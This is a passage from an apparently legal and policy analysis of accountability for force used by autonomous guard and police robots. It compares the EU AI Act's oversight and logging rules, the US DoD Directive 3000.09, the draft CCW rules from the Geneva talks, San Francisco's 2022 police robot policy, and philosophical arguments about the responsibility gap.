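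The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Six months is short for a standing rule. If the security manager writes one in March and the robot shoots someone under it in November, a firm that deletes its logs after six months will have deleted any log entry showing who wrote the rule. An authority could object that six months is not a suitable period for an armed robot, and it would probably be right, but investigators would still lack the entry.

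The Act also does not require a hash chain or a copy of the log outside the firm. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but this does not cover a firm that edits its own log.

### Two named people for a face match

For remote biometric identification systems, the Act does require a record of who checked the system's results. These systems recognise people by their faces or other bodily features, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. Suppose the guard robot compares every face with photographs of people banned from the site and reports a match. Under Article 14(5), the firm may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Article 12(3), the log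 must identify those people and record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched and what input produced the match.

This is close to the two-key arrangement for A and B, and stricter in one respect. A and B must each check the match separately, so B can't countersign A's opinion by phone. But they confirm only who the person is, so both could correctly recognise a dismissed employee at the gate and have no say in whether the robot sprays him.

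The rule also fits some robots badly. The firm could instead load photographs of its staff and have the robot treat everyone it doesn't recognise as an intruder. This seems more dangerous, because a hood or a bad camera angle can make the robot target a colleague. Yet the two-person check applies to action "on the basis of the identification resulting from the system", and a failure to recognise someone is arguably not an identification. Likewise, the system must log the input only when a search leads to a match.

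The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. If one officer checks a match alone, it isn't entirely clear whether the log must name that officer, because Article 12(3) refers to the people who verify matches under Article 14(5). It probably must, since Article 12(3) contains no exception of its own.

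Elsewhere, the Act requires names mainly on paperwork. The people responsible for testing a high-risk system sign and date the test reports. Whoever signs the declaration that the product complies gives their name and function, and the provider keeps the declaration for ten years. Registration entries in the EU's database include the name of whoever submits them on behalf of the provider or deployer. The face-match rule appears to be the only one that requires a name for a decision somebody makes while the system is running. A security firm could therefore comply fully with the Act and still be unable to say who enabled level four.

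Article 5 bans police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims or preventing an imminent threat to life. Even then, police need permission from a judge or an independent authority, and the use must be limited to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people concerned. In an emergency, they may start without permission if they request it within 24 hours. The procedure is very like a high-force authorisation by an outside official, but it covers only identifying people. The Act requires no similar permission before a police robot shoots someone, so any such requirement has to come from police law.

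### Fines fall on organisations

Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for breaches by "operators". The Act uses this word for providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, not for the person at the controls. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

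An independent security firm with 200 employees and a turnover of €40 million counts as medium-sized, so its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million. A firm with the same turnover and 1,000 employees is too big for either category, so its maximum is €15 million. Security firms tend to have many employees relative to their revenue, so the employee threshold could matter quite a lot.

A does not pay these fines. An individual can be a deployer, for example a self-employed guard who uses their own robot at work, but an employee who follows the firm's procedures uses the robot under the firm's authority, so the firm is the deployer. If the deployer is a police force, the member state decides whether and to what extent public bodies can be fined.

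The fine is also for breaching a duty rather than for causing injury. A firm that puts an untrained operator at the console has broken the law even if nobody gets hurt. If the firm trained A properly, gave A a working stop button and kept the logs, Article 99 gives the authorities no obvious reason to fine it for a terrible decision by A. When authorities set the size of a fine, they must consider how many people suffered and how badly. None of the money goes to the bystander under Article 99, so compensation depends on other law.

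### Does the Act cover a robot that uses force?

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act where, and in so far as, they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it also covers a private contractor that guards an army base for defence purposes. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the exclusion should no longer cover an army's robot when the army lends it to the police for crowd control.

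A very simple robot might fall outside the Act for another reason. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A gun that fires whenever a heat sensor's reading passes a fixed threshold makes no inference, so it may not be an AI system.

For police, the natural place to look is the law-enforcement heading of Annex III. It has five entries:

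- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending, or their personality or past criminal behaviour
- profiling people during criminal investigations

All five entries concern judging people or evidence, and none mentions physical force. A police robot might still fall under the fourth entry if its software estimates how likely the person in front of it is to attack. It would then be high-risk because of that prediction, so a robot that shot without predicting anything would not be high-risk.

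Other headings cover some guard robots, more or less by accident. A robot that recognises faces at a distance is high-risk whoever uses it. So is one that recognises emotions, which the Act defines to include inferring a person's *intentions* from biometric data. A private guard robot that infers from someone's face or way of walking that they mean to attack may therefore be high-risk. At the border, a system is high-risk if public authorities use it to detect people, unless the national security exclusion applies. The same patrol robot could therefore be high-risk at a border but exempt from the Act's oversight requirements outside a police station.

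The European Commission can add entries to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed. Law enforcement is one of them, so the Commission could add police robots that use force if it found that they pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed. Private security is not a listed area, so adding it would require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

### The route through machinery law

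Under Article 6(1), an AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, and those laws require an outside body to check it before sale. For a ground robot, the obvious law is the Machinery Regulation of 2023. It requires such checks for only a few categories, chiefly machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and can change their own behaviour. Software that keeps a robot arm from hitting workers is a plausible example.

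A robot armed with guns falls outside the Machinery Regulation. The regulation's list of excluded products, reproduced by the Italian technical information site Certifico, includes "weapons, including firearms". The list also excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". An ordinary patrol robot that police buy from a catalogue is presumably still covered, because it wasn't specially designed for them.

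If the guard robot can only talk and block people's way, it is machinery, and its safety software may have to meet strict requirements. Perversely, if the manufacturer builds in a gun, the robot probably becomes a weapon and those requirements no longer apply. Some cases are unclear, such as when a security firm bolts a gun onto a robot it bought as machinery, or when the robot carries only an irritant spray, which is treated as a weapon in some countries and sold over the counter in others.

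The Act's list of product laws also includes the law on radio equipment, so a robot might have become high-risk because it uses Wi-Fi. The Omnibus removed most of that possibility. An outside check no longer counts towards classifying a product as high-risk if the product needs it solely because of risks such as radio interference, rather than risks to health and safety.

In a bigger change, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws in Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A but mostly don't apply to those in Section B, where the sector's own rules have to take the duties into account. The reason given for the move was that the Act's rules and the machinery rules might overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes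 the practical effect as an exclusion of technical obligations.

To fill the gap, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on design (including Articles 12 and 14), quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore have to make AI-controlled machines that people can oversee. But the list omits Article 26, so a factory that buys such a machine will have no duty under these provisions to put a competent person with authority in charge. General workplace safety law may require something similar. The fines in Article 99 don't carry over either, so penalties depend on machinery law.

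The Machinery Regulation has its own logging rules. Control systems must keep a record of interventions and of new safety software versions for five years. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. Both records exist only to show authorities, on request, that the machine complies. They could also be useful after an accident. A record of an intervention might show that somebody had disabled a safety function, but the rules don't expressly require it to name that person.

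For the four users, the results look roughly like this:

| User of the robot | Do the AI Act's oversight duties apply? | Does machinery law apply? | Must a log name the person who enables force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, armed robot on a base | No, if the use is exclusively military | No | No |
| Police force, armed robot | Only if it also does something on the Annex III list, such as recognising faces or predicting offences | No, if it is a weapon or specially designed for police | No. The log names people who verify a face match, though national law may waive the second person |
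| Security firm, armed robot | Only if it also does something on the list, such as recognising faces or inferring intentions | Probably not, because it is a weapon | No. The log names the two people who verify a face match |
| Factory, unarmed robot that keeps people away from a dangerous machine | Not directly. Design and logging duties come through machinery law if the robot needs an outside safety check | Yes | No |

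As the last column shows, EU law on AI and machinery does not require a named operator for the decision to use force in any of these cases. An organisation that wants a named operator has to appoint one voluntarily or find the duty in some other law.

### Dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. If the guard robot injured a bystander in December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply yet, regardless of what the robot can recognise.

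Article 111 also exempts high-risk robots that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the official text of the Omnibus, the exemption applies to the model rather than the individual machine. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one face-recognising guard robot in November 2027, it can still sell identical ones in 2030 without building in any of Article 14's five abilities. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and avoid significant redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities, including police forces, lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, but those intended for private security firms have no such deadline.

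### A comparison with South Korea

The AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026 in South Korea, where DODAAM builds its sentry guns. It requires businesses to have people manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, and to keep documents showing what they have done. It is much less specific than Article 14, which lists five things supervisors must be able to do. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly €20,000), which is negligible for a large company. The Act also exempts AI for national defence and security, so it does not cover the country's best-known autonomous guns. The EU Act would exclude a European army's guns for much the same reason.

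### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't define "effective". The Act is stricter about accuracy, requiring the provider to state in the instructions for use how accurate the robot is and how it measured this. Without a comparable figure for oversight, oversight could become a formality in which the provider ticks off five abilities, the deployer files a training certificate, and A approves requests all night without assessing them.

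Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The tests must show that the system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including human oversight. The technical documentation must also include an assessment of the oversight measures. These provisions suggest that a provider must test whether a person can control the robot's gun, just as it must test the robot's camera.

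Such tests are feasible. A provider could run simulated alarms in which the robot sometimes selects a colleague as its target, display each target for five seconds and count how often operators stop the robot in time. Airports already do something similar during routine screening, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A security firm could do the same with false intruders, provided it took extreme care to keep the robot's gun locked during the drill.

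The number of trials is a problem. If each trial is independent and an operator makes no mistakes in n trials, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 59    p ≈ 5%
n = 299   p ≈ 1%
```

To show that A would miss fewer than one wrong target in a hundred, the firm would need 299 drills without a miss. That is feasible on a simulator over several months. But the drills would test A when A half expects one, whereas a real alarm may come after weeks without incident. The results would also be weak evidence of how well a new colleague would perform on A's shift.

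A more basic difficulty is that the provider has to test the robot before sale, often with its own staff as operators, while the people who will oversee it in use work for the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to train those people, but not to measure how well they oversee the robot. Of the systems in Annex III, only the biometric ones may currently need assessment by an independent body, so most providers would assess their own oversight measures.

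Records of real decisions could help if they contained enough information. A 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, began by observing that few organisations can show the full context in which somebody approved an AI system's output. Royce Priem commented that some facts, such as what a doctor saw on the screen and whether the doctor could still intervene, exist only at the moment of the decision and can't be reconstructed later if the system doesn't capture them then. A forum comment has no legal weight, but the point seems right, and it also applies to A. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to record either fact.

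Some parts of Article 14 are easier to test than others. The stop button can be tested as readily as a car's brakes, both for whether it works and for how quickly. Testing whether operators notice a wrong target takes effort, and a firm that ran regular drills would have much better evidence than one that only held certificates. Simulator averages cannot settle whether A was right to enable level four at 02:14, because that is a judgement about one situation. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to set a minimum for drills. Unless those guidelines or a technical standard set a threshold, each provider will choose its own.

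## Military and police rules on who may authorise force

EU law on AI and machinery does not require anyone to record who enabled a robot's gun, so any such duty would have to come from the rules that armies and police forces make for themselves. These rules usually establish who may authorise force, and most name a rank or a chain of command, but they contain little about recording which person gave the authorisation.

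### What the American directive requires of people

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is probably the most detailed public rule on armed autonomous machines. It is internal policy rather than law, and it applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed robots.

The directive requires anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon, directs its use or operates it to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, any relevant treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. If the guard robot stood on an American base, A would have this duty as the operator and B as the authorising official. So would an officer who told A to watch the north yard that night. B would still have the duty even though A pressed the button.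 But the directive contains no test for appropriate care and no method for dividing the blame if all three were a little careless.

In its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Liang pointed out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. If the right officials approve a weapon, the directive allows it to select and engage targets by itself after activation. A human therefore doesn't have to approve every shot, and all the human judgement may come before activation.

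Some of the design rules would help A a lot. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. If the guard robot were still following someone when command 0417 expired at 02:24, it would have to break off or ask A. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the machine will perform, and the procedures for switching functions on and off must be clear. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do.

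### Who approves the weapon

Before the US military formally develops an autonomous weapon, three officials normally have to approve it: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the one for research. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both approvals in cases of urgent military need.

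Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The most important are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. Other exemptions cover certain weapons used against *materiel*, meaning equipment rather than people. For the guard robot, the rules would work out roughly like this:

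| How the army means to use the robot | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|
| A selects each person before the robot fires, and the robot has no autonomous mode | No |
| A enables level four for ten minutes, and the robot selects people while A watches | Yes |
| The robot selects incoming drones in a sudden attack on a staffed base, and A can stop it | No |
| The robot selects people by itself and uses only irritant spray | Yes, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons covers only materiel |

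The rule in the last row is sensible because a designer can't avoid the review by replacing the gun with a less harmful weapon if the robot still selects which people to target. The three officials must review the robot again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change enough to fall outside the original approval. Regional commanders who use such weapons must stay within what the officials approved.

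These approvals resemble the permission that *ARC* would give a care robot for one task and one site. They allow the army to own the robot and use it in a certain way. None of the three officials decides whether to enable level four at 02:14. Since each official holds a unique post, an investigator could easily find out who approved the weapon. The directive provides no comparable way to identify the sergeant who switched it on.

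### A traceable machine

The directive lists "traceable" as one of five ethical principles for military AI. This principle means that the relevant staff should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit. An engineer could use this material to work out why the robot took a colleague for an intruder, but it would not necessarily include A's name, so the principle may not fill this gap.

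The directive also requires protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. This is a good reason to use something like Chepuri and Srivastava's signed commands, but the directive does not require them. A console with one strong password shared by the whole platoon might also keep the enemy out.

The directive explicitly says that guidance on buying weapons must require somebody to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from the senior review. The record could then show why the army treated a robot as semi-autonomous. The directive leaves it to other orders to identify the person who activates the weapon. Military units keep logs under those orders, which may well show who was on duty.

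### Changes in 2026

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

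The memorandum requires the update to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals but does not require anyone to log what each one decided. A classified annex was due on the same schedule. If it contains stricter rules on who may activate a weapon, outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows them.

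The memorandum is much firmer in requiring agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed a quarrel with the AI company Anthropic, which, as Liang recounts, had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A manufacturer therefore could not insist on holding a third key to the guard robot's level four. People under military command would hold all the keys, which somewhat simplifies the question of responsibility but also removes a party that might have refused to authorise the force.

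Congress has considered going further. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would turn the directive's review process into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote that summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

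After the shooting in the yard, investigators could learn from the record of target selection that the robot fired because it detected a warm, moving shape inside the fence. They would need another record to learn who had instructed it to treat warm, moving shapes there as targets.

### Britain's senior officers for AI

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a directive the ministry published in November 2024, requires each of the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the rules.

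This gives Parliament or an inquiry a specific person to summon, which a general statement about human responsibility does not. But the officer's job is to ensure that the organisation has sound procedures, and he or she would probably not be involved in a decision made at 02:14. If A enabled level four carelessly despite good training and a good console, the senior officer might have nothing to answer for. Britain and the United States both make specific posts responsible for the slow decisions that come before a weapon is in use, and rely on the ordinary chain of command for the fast ones.

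### What states negotiated in Geneva

International negotiators have tried to write common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Its Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on a possible "set of elements" for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group deliberately left open whether that instrument would be a treaty.

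The first paragraph on accountability in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". An army could not answer a complaint about the bystander by blaming the robot's software. The second paragraph requires states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

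Under the rest of that part, states *should* provide understandable controls, instructions and training, but they *must* have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, and for acting on them. The draft does not require a state to record who authorised an attack. The duty to investigate arguably implies such a record, since an investigation that can't establish who enabled the weapon is hardly effective. A state could reply that it will interview the soldiers instead. The draft doesn't specify a method, so both readings are possible.

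Another part of the draft resembles the signed command. It says that states should control the weapon's effects by limiting its types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements it may undertake by itself. Command 0417 had fields for the area and the time, and it would be easy to add fields for target types and number of engagements. It also had a field for the issuer, which the draft lacks, so a commander could comply by carefully setting every limit on an unsigned form.

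Under the draft, a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, which makes it hard to avoid these rules by adding a human at an early stage. Shortly before the group adopted its final report, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The Super aEgis II would therefore probably count even if a customer always uses the password, provided the gun can still select and shoot people by itself.

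### What became of traceability

The December draft did not mention traceability, and participants in an online consultation asked for the agreed language to be restored, as Acheson reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). It had been restored by 3 September, the day before the group finished. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's debate, shows that several speakers welcomed a requirement that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots were unhappy that "explainable" had been dropped.

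The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it a week later, he said that its measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, did not use the word "traceable". The adopted report very likely still includes traceability, since delegates spent the last evening of talks mostly disputing other paragraphs, but the summary does not confirm this.

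Even if the traceability requirement did survive, it may not identify A. It belonged to the part about understanding the weapon, not the part about accountability. During the September debate, a speaker from Nottingham University complained that the terms were undefined and proposed definitions, including one of traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing" the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Under that definition, the log would presumably have to include A's command as an input, but not A's name. The American directive's "traceable" principle has the same weakness, so negotiators who want names recorded would need to ask for that separately.

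The same speaker pointed out that the September draft kept the word "human" in the accountability part's chain of command, but left it out of an earlier paragraph that required a "responsible chain of command and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement from the March session, had already insisted that these chains must always be human. The omission matters because software could plausibly pass orders between a commander and a weapon within a few years, and a chain with a scheduling program in the middle would satisfy the looser wording.

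Other delegations worried more about a new qualification in the September draft, which told states to consider certain factors "as feasible" when exercising human judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, since an army in a fast-moving battle could always claim that closer supervision was not feasible.

Turkey agreed to join the consensus only on its own reading of the text, which it asked the chair to record. It said that the document creates no new legal obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that human control need not be constant or direct. It added that weapons may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. The ten-minute authorisation fits this description, and the standing rule that the security manager wrote in March seems to fit it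 too. If other states read the text the same way, the responsible human in the chain could be someone who made one decision eight months before the shot.

### The November conference

The report then went to the Convention's Review Conference in Geneva. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from over 40 before the March session (Varella, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

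Jurist, a legal news site, reported that the conference ended on 21 November by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The conference did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only at the end of the two years whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had said that human control is important but that each state should choose the form it takes. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and most participating governments agreed with them that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria had warned in September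 that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the open issues. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The Swiss president of the conference defended the compromise as a significant step forward, given that any large power could have blocked it.

Russia's argument has some force about individuals. A soldier who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians already commits a crime, even without a new treaty. Existing law helps less when nobody can prove which soldier did it. A treaty could require logs that provide this proof, much as the EU AI Act requires logs to identify the people who verify face matches. So far, negotiators have argued mainly about which weapons to prohibit, how much control humans must have and whether the rules will be binding. They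 could add a logging requirement during the drafting in 2027 and 2028, though even a binding protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

### San Francisco's three senior posts

A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer needs a reason that applies to that particular person at that moment. This makes it harder to authorise deadly force in advance, and may explain why the most discussed police rule assigned the decision to such a high rank.

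California passed a law in 2021 that requires police forces to get their local elected body's approval for a written policy on military equipment, including remotely controlled ground vehicles. San Francisco's police already had such robots, mainly for inspecting suspected bombs and looking into dangerous buildings. An early draft of the city's policy would have forbidden using robots as force against any person. The police struck out that sentence and proposed allowing robots to be used as deadly force when lives were at imminent risk.

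On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors approved an amended version of the policy by 8 votes to 3. Before using a robot for deadly force, officers had to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise that use. Operators steered the robots by remote control, so the policy did not let a machine choose whom to kill.

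The rule depended on the type of force, but the types overlapped. The police said they had no plans to fit guns but might fit explosive charges, which could breach a barricaded building, or incapacitate or disorient a dangerous suspect. The same charge could therefore open a door, stun someone or kill them, yet only deadly use expressly required approval from one of the three senior officers. If an incident commander approves a charge to open a door and it kills someone standing behind it, the commander may honestly have authorised only force below the deadly level. With the guard robot's numbered levels, the designer could at least treat every explosive charge as level four, whatever the officer intends it to do.

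Police wanted to keep the option for rare emergencies in which officers couldn't approach a gunman or suicide bomber without being killed. In Dallas in 2016, for example, police used a robot to carry an explosive to a gunman and kill him. Police could argue that if they may lawfully shoot such a man from behind a wall, they should also be allowed to reach him with a machine. Opponents replied that an officer steering a robot from a safe distance is not defending his or her own life, and that police will be tempted to use a weapon sooner if it puts them at no risk. Both sides seem partly right. The police argument is strongest when the suspect is actively killing people, and the opponents' argument is strongest when he is merely surrounded and refusing to come out.

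After a week of protests, the board reversed itself. On 6 December, it barred the deadly use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

### Logs, moratoriums and bans

The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, has proposed broader rules for police robots. Humans would make the decisions about force, robots would keep automatic audit logs, and police would observe a moratorium on using robots for force. The proposals work best in sequence, starting with the moratorium. It would give legislators time to decide whether they ever want robots that use force, while police learned from unarmed robots whether the logs were reliable. Police could then discover problems such as several officers sharing a login while robots were only doing tasks like delivering a telephone to a hostage-taker.

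A police chief could object that officers may face another bomber before the moratorium ends. Legislators could respond with a narrow exception that one senior officer may invoke, but the result would be similar to San Francisco's policy with a log added. The log would be an improvement, because the annual reports that California's 2021 law requires from police forces cover military equipment use, complaints and audits, but aren't designed to show who gave a particular order.

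American states have mostly dealt with armed drones by banning them, but the bans cover different levels of force. North Dakota's 2015 law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons, but not with tear gas or Tasers. Illinois went further in 2023 and banned both lethal and non-lethal weapons on police drones. Both laws concern aircraft, so they would not cover a wheeled robot with the same weapon. A 2023 Massachusetts bill, supported by the robot maker Boston Dynamics, would have covered both drones and ground robots, with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal.

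A ban simplifies the legal question about the authorising official. Nobody can validly authorise a banned weapon, so an official who does so has broken the rule whether or not the decision was reasonable, though investigators still have to find out who gave the authorisation.

### A name, a rank or a chain of command

The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who may authorise force | What record it requires |
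|---|---|---|
| US directive of 2023 | Three senior posts approve the type of weapon. Commanders and operators decide on each use | Auditable technology and data, without a duty to name the person who activates the weapon |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | Someone within a responsible human chain of command | None that names the person |
| San Francisco policy of November 2022, reversed a week later | Any one of three senior police posts, for deadly force only | None in the clause on robots |
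| Policing Project proposals | A human, after a moratorium | An automatic audit log |
| State bans on armed police drones | Nobody | Not applicable |

None of the official rules in the table requires a named operator. San Francisco's came closest, because only three people could have given a valid approval, and an investigator could have questioned them all in an afternoon. On a large military base, the chain of command above A might contain a dozen people, several of whom could plausibly have told A to enable level four.

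Even if only three people may authorise force, they can disagree about who approved what. The assistant chief might say that the chief approved the robot by telephone, while the chief might remember approving only a breaching charge. Requiring a certain rank narrows down who could have made the decision, and makes it more likely that this person has some experience and something to lose. It doesn't prove what that person decided, or that the officer at the controls waited for the decision. San Francisco's clause did not mention that officer, who would have driven the robot up to the suspect and set off the charge. The American directive places a duty of care on the operator, so a soldier in the same position could not simply say that the decision belonged to somebody more senior.

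## Moral blame and criminal responsibility of the person who authorises

The robot, not A or B, picked out the bystander in the yard, six minutes after A enabled level four. Some philosophers conclude that nobody may deserve the blame in cases like this. Criminal courts have a related difficulty, because the most serious crimes usually require that the accused intended the harm or knew it would happen.

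### The responsibility gap

The phrase comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible when it behaves that way, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
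3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise it closely either, because it is too fast or has better information than the person watching.
5. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may have proved that the average wait would fall over time, but could not have foreseen this particular wait.

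Many armed robots do not fit step 3 because their rules stay the same during use. This is true of a sentry gun that looks for heat and movement, and of a robot whose image recognition the manufacturer trained and then froze. Matthias also makes a weaker point, which does apply to the second robot, that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so engineers have to infer it from tests. Those tests do give an error rate, but Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible.

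This seems the weakest part of the argument. Suppose tests show that the guard robot mistakes a worker for an intruder in 3% of encounters. A cannot know whether the robot will make that mistake tonight, but knows enough to ask whether ten minutes at level four are worth the risk.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the ethics of war instead:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can justly answer for the people it kills. To kill enemies without this is to treat them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
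2. If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The programmers may have warned the buyer about its limits. The more the weapon makes its own choices, the less they control it anyway.
4. The same is true of the commander.
5. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
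6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow's example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, with full knowledge of the situation and for its own reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow grants that a weapon whose autonomy only makes it unpredictable may be close enough to long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk of stray shells. A guard robot that mistakes a warm shape for an intruder is much more like the artillery than the aircraft, so this argument does not absolve A.

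It would apply better to a machine that resembled a child soldier, Sparrow's other comparison. A child can make enough choices that the commander isn't fully in control, but isn't mature enough to bear the blame. A robot that takes its plans from a language model, like the ones Chepuri and Srivastava had in mind, is perhaps somewhere between a shell and a child.

Sparrow accepts that having A approve every shot would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to stop requiring this approval because people are slow and enemies can jam radio links. Even an operator who makes the final decision may depend on the machine for the facts. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile relies on whatever produced the icon, and A relies on the machine in the same way when the screen draws a red box around somebody.

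Sparrow became more cautious in a later paper, *Robots and respect*. Partway through, he provisionally concludes that none of the objections considered up to that point rules out autonomous weapons in certain constrained roles against particular sorts of target. He still thinks their use against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

### Blame for taking the risk

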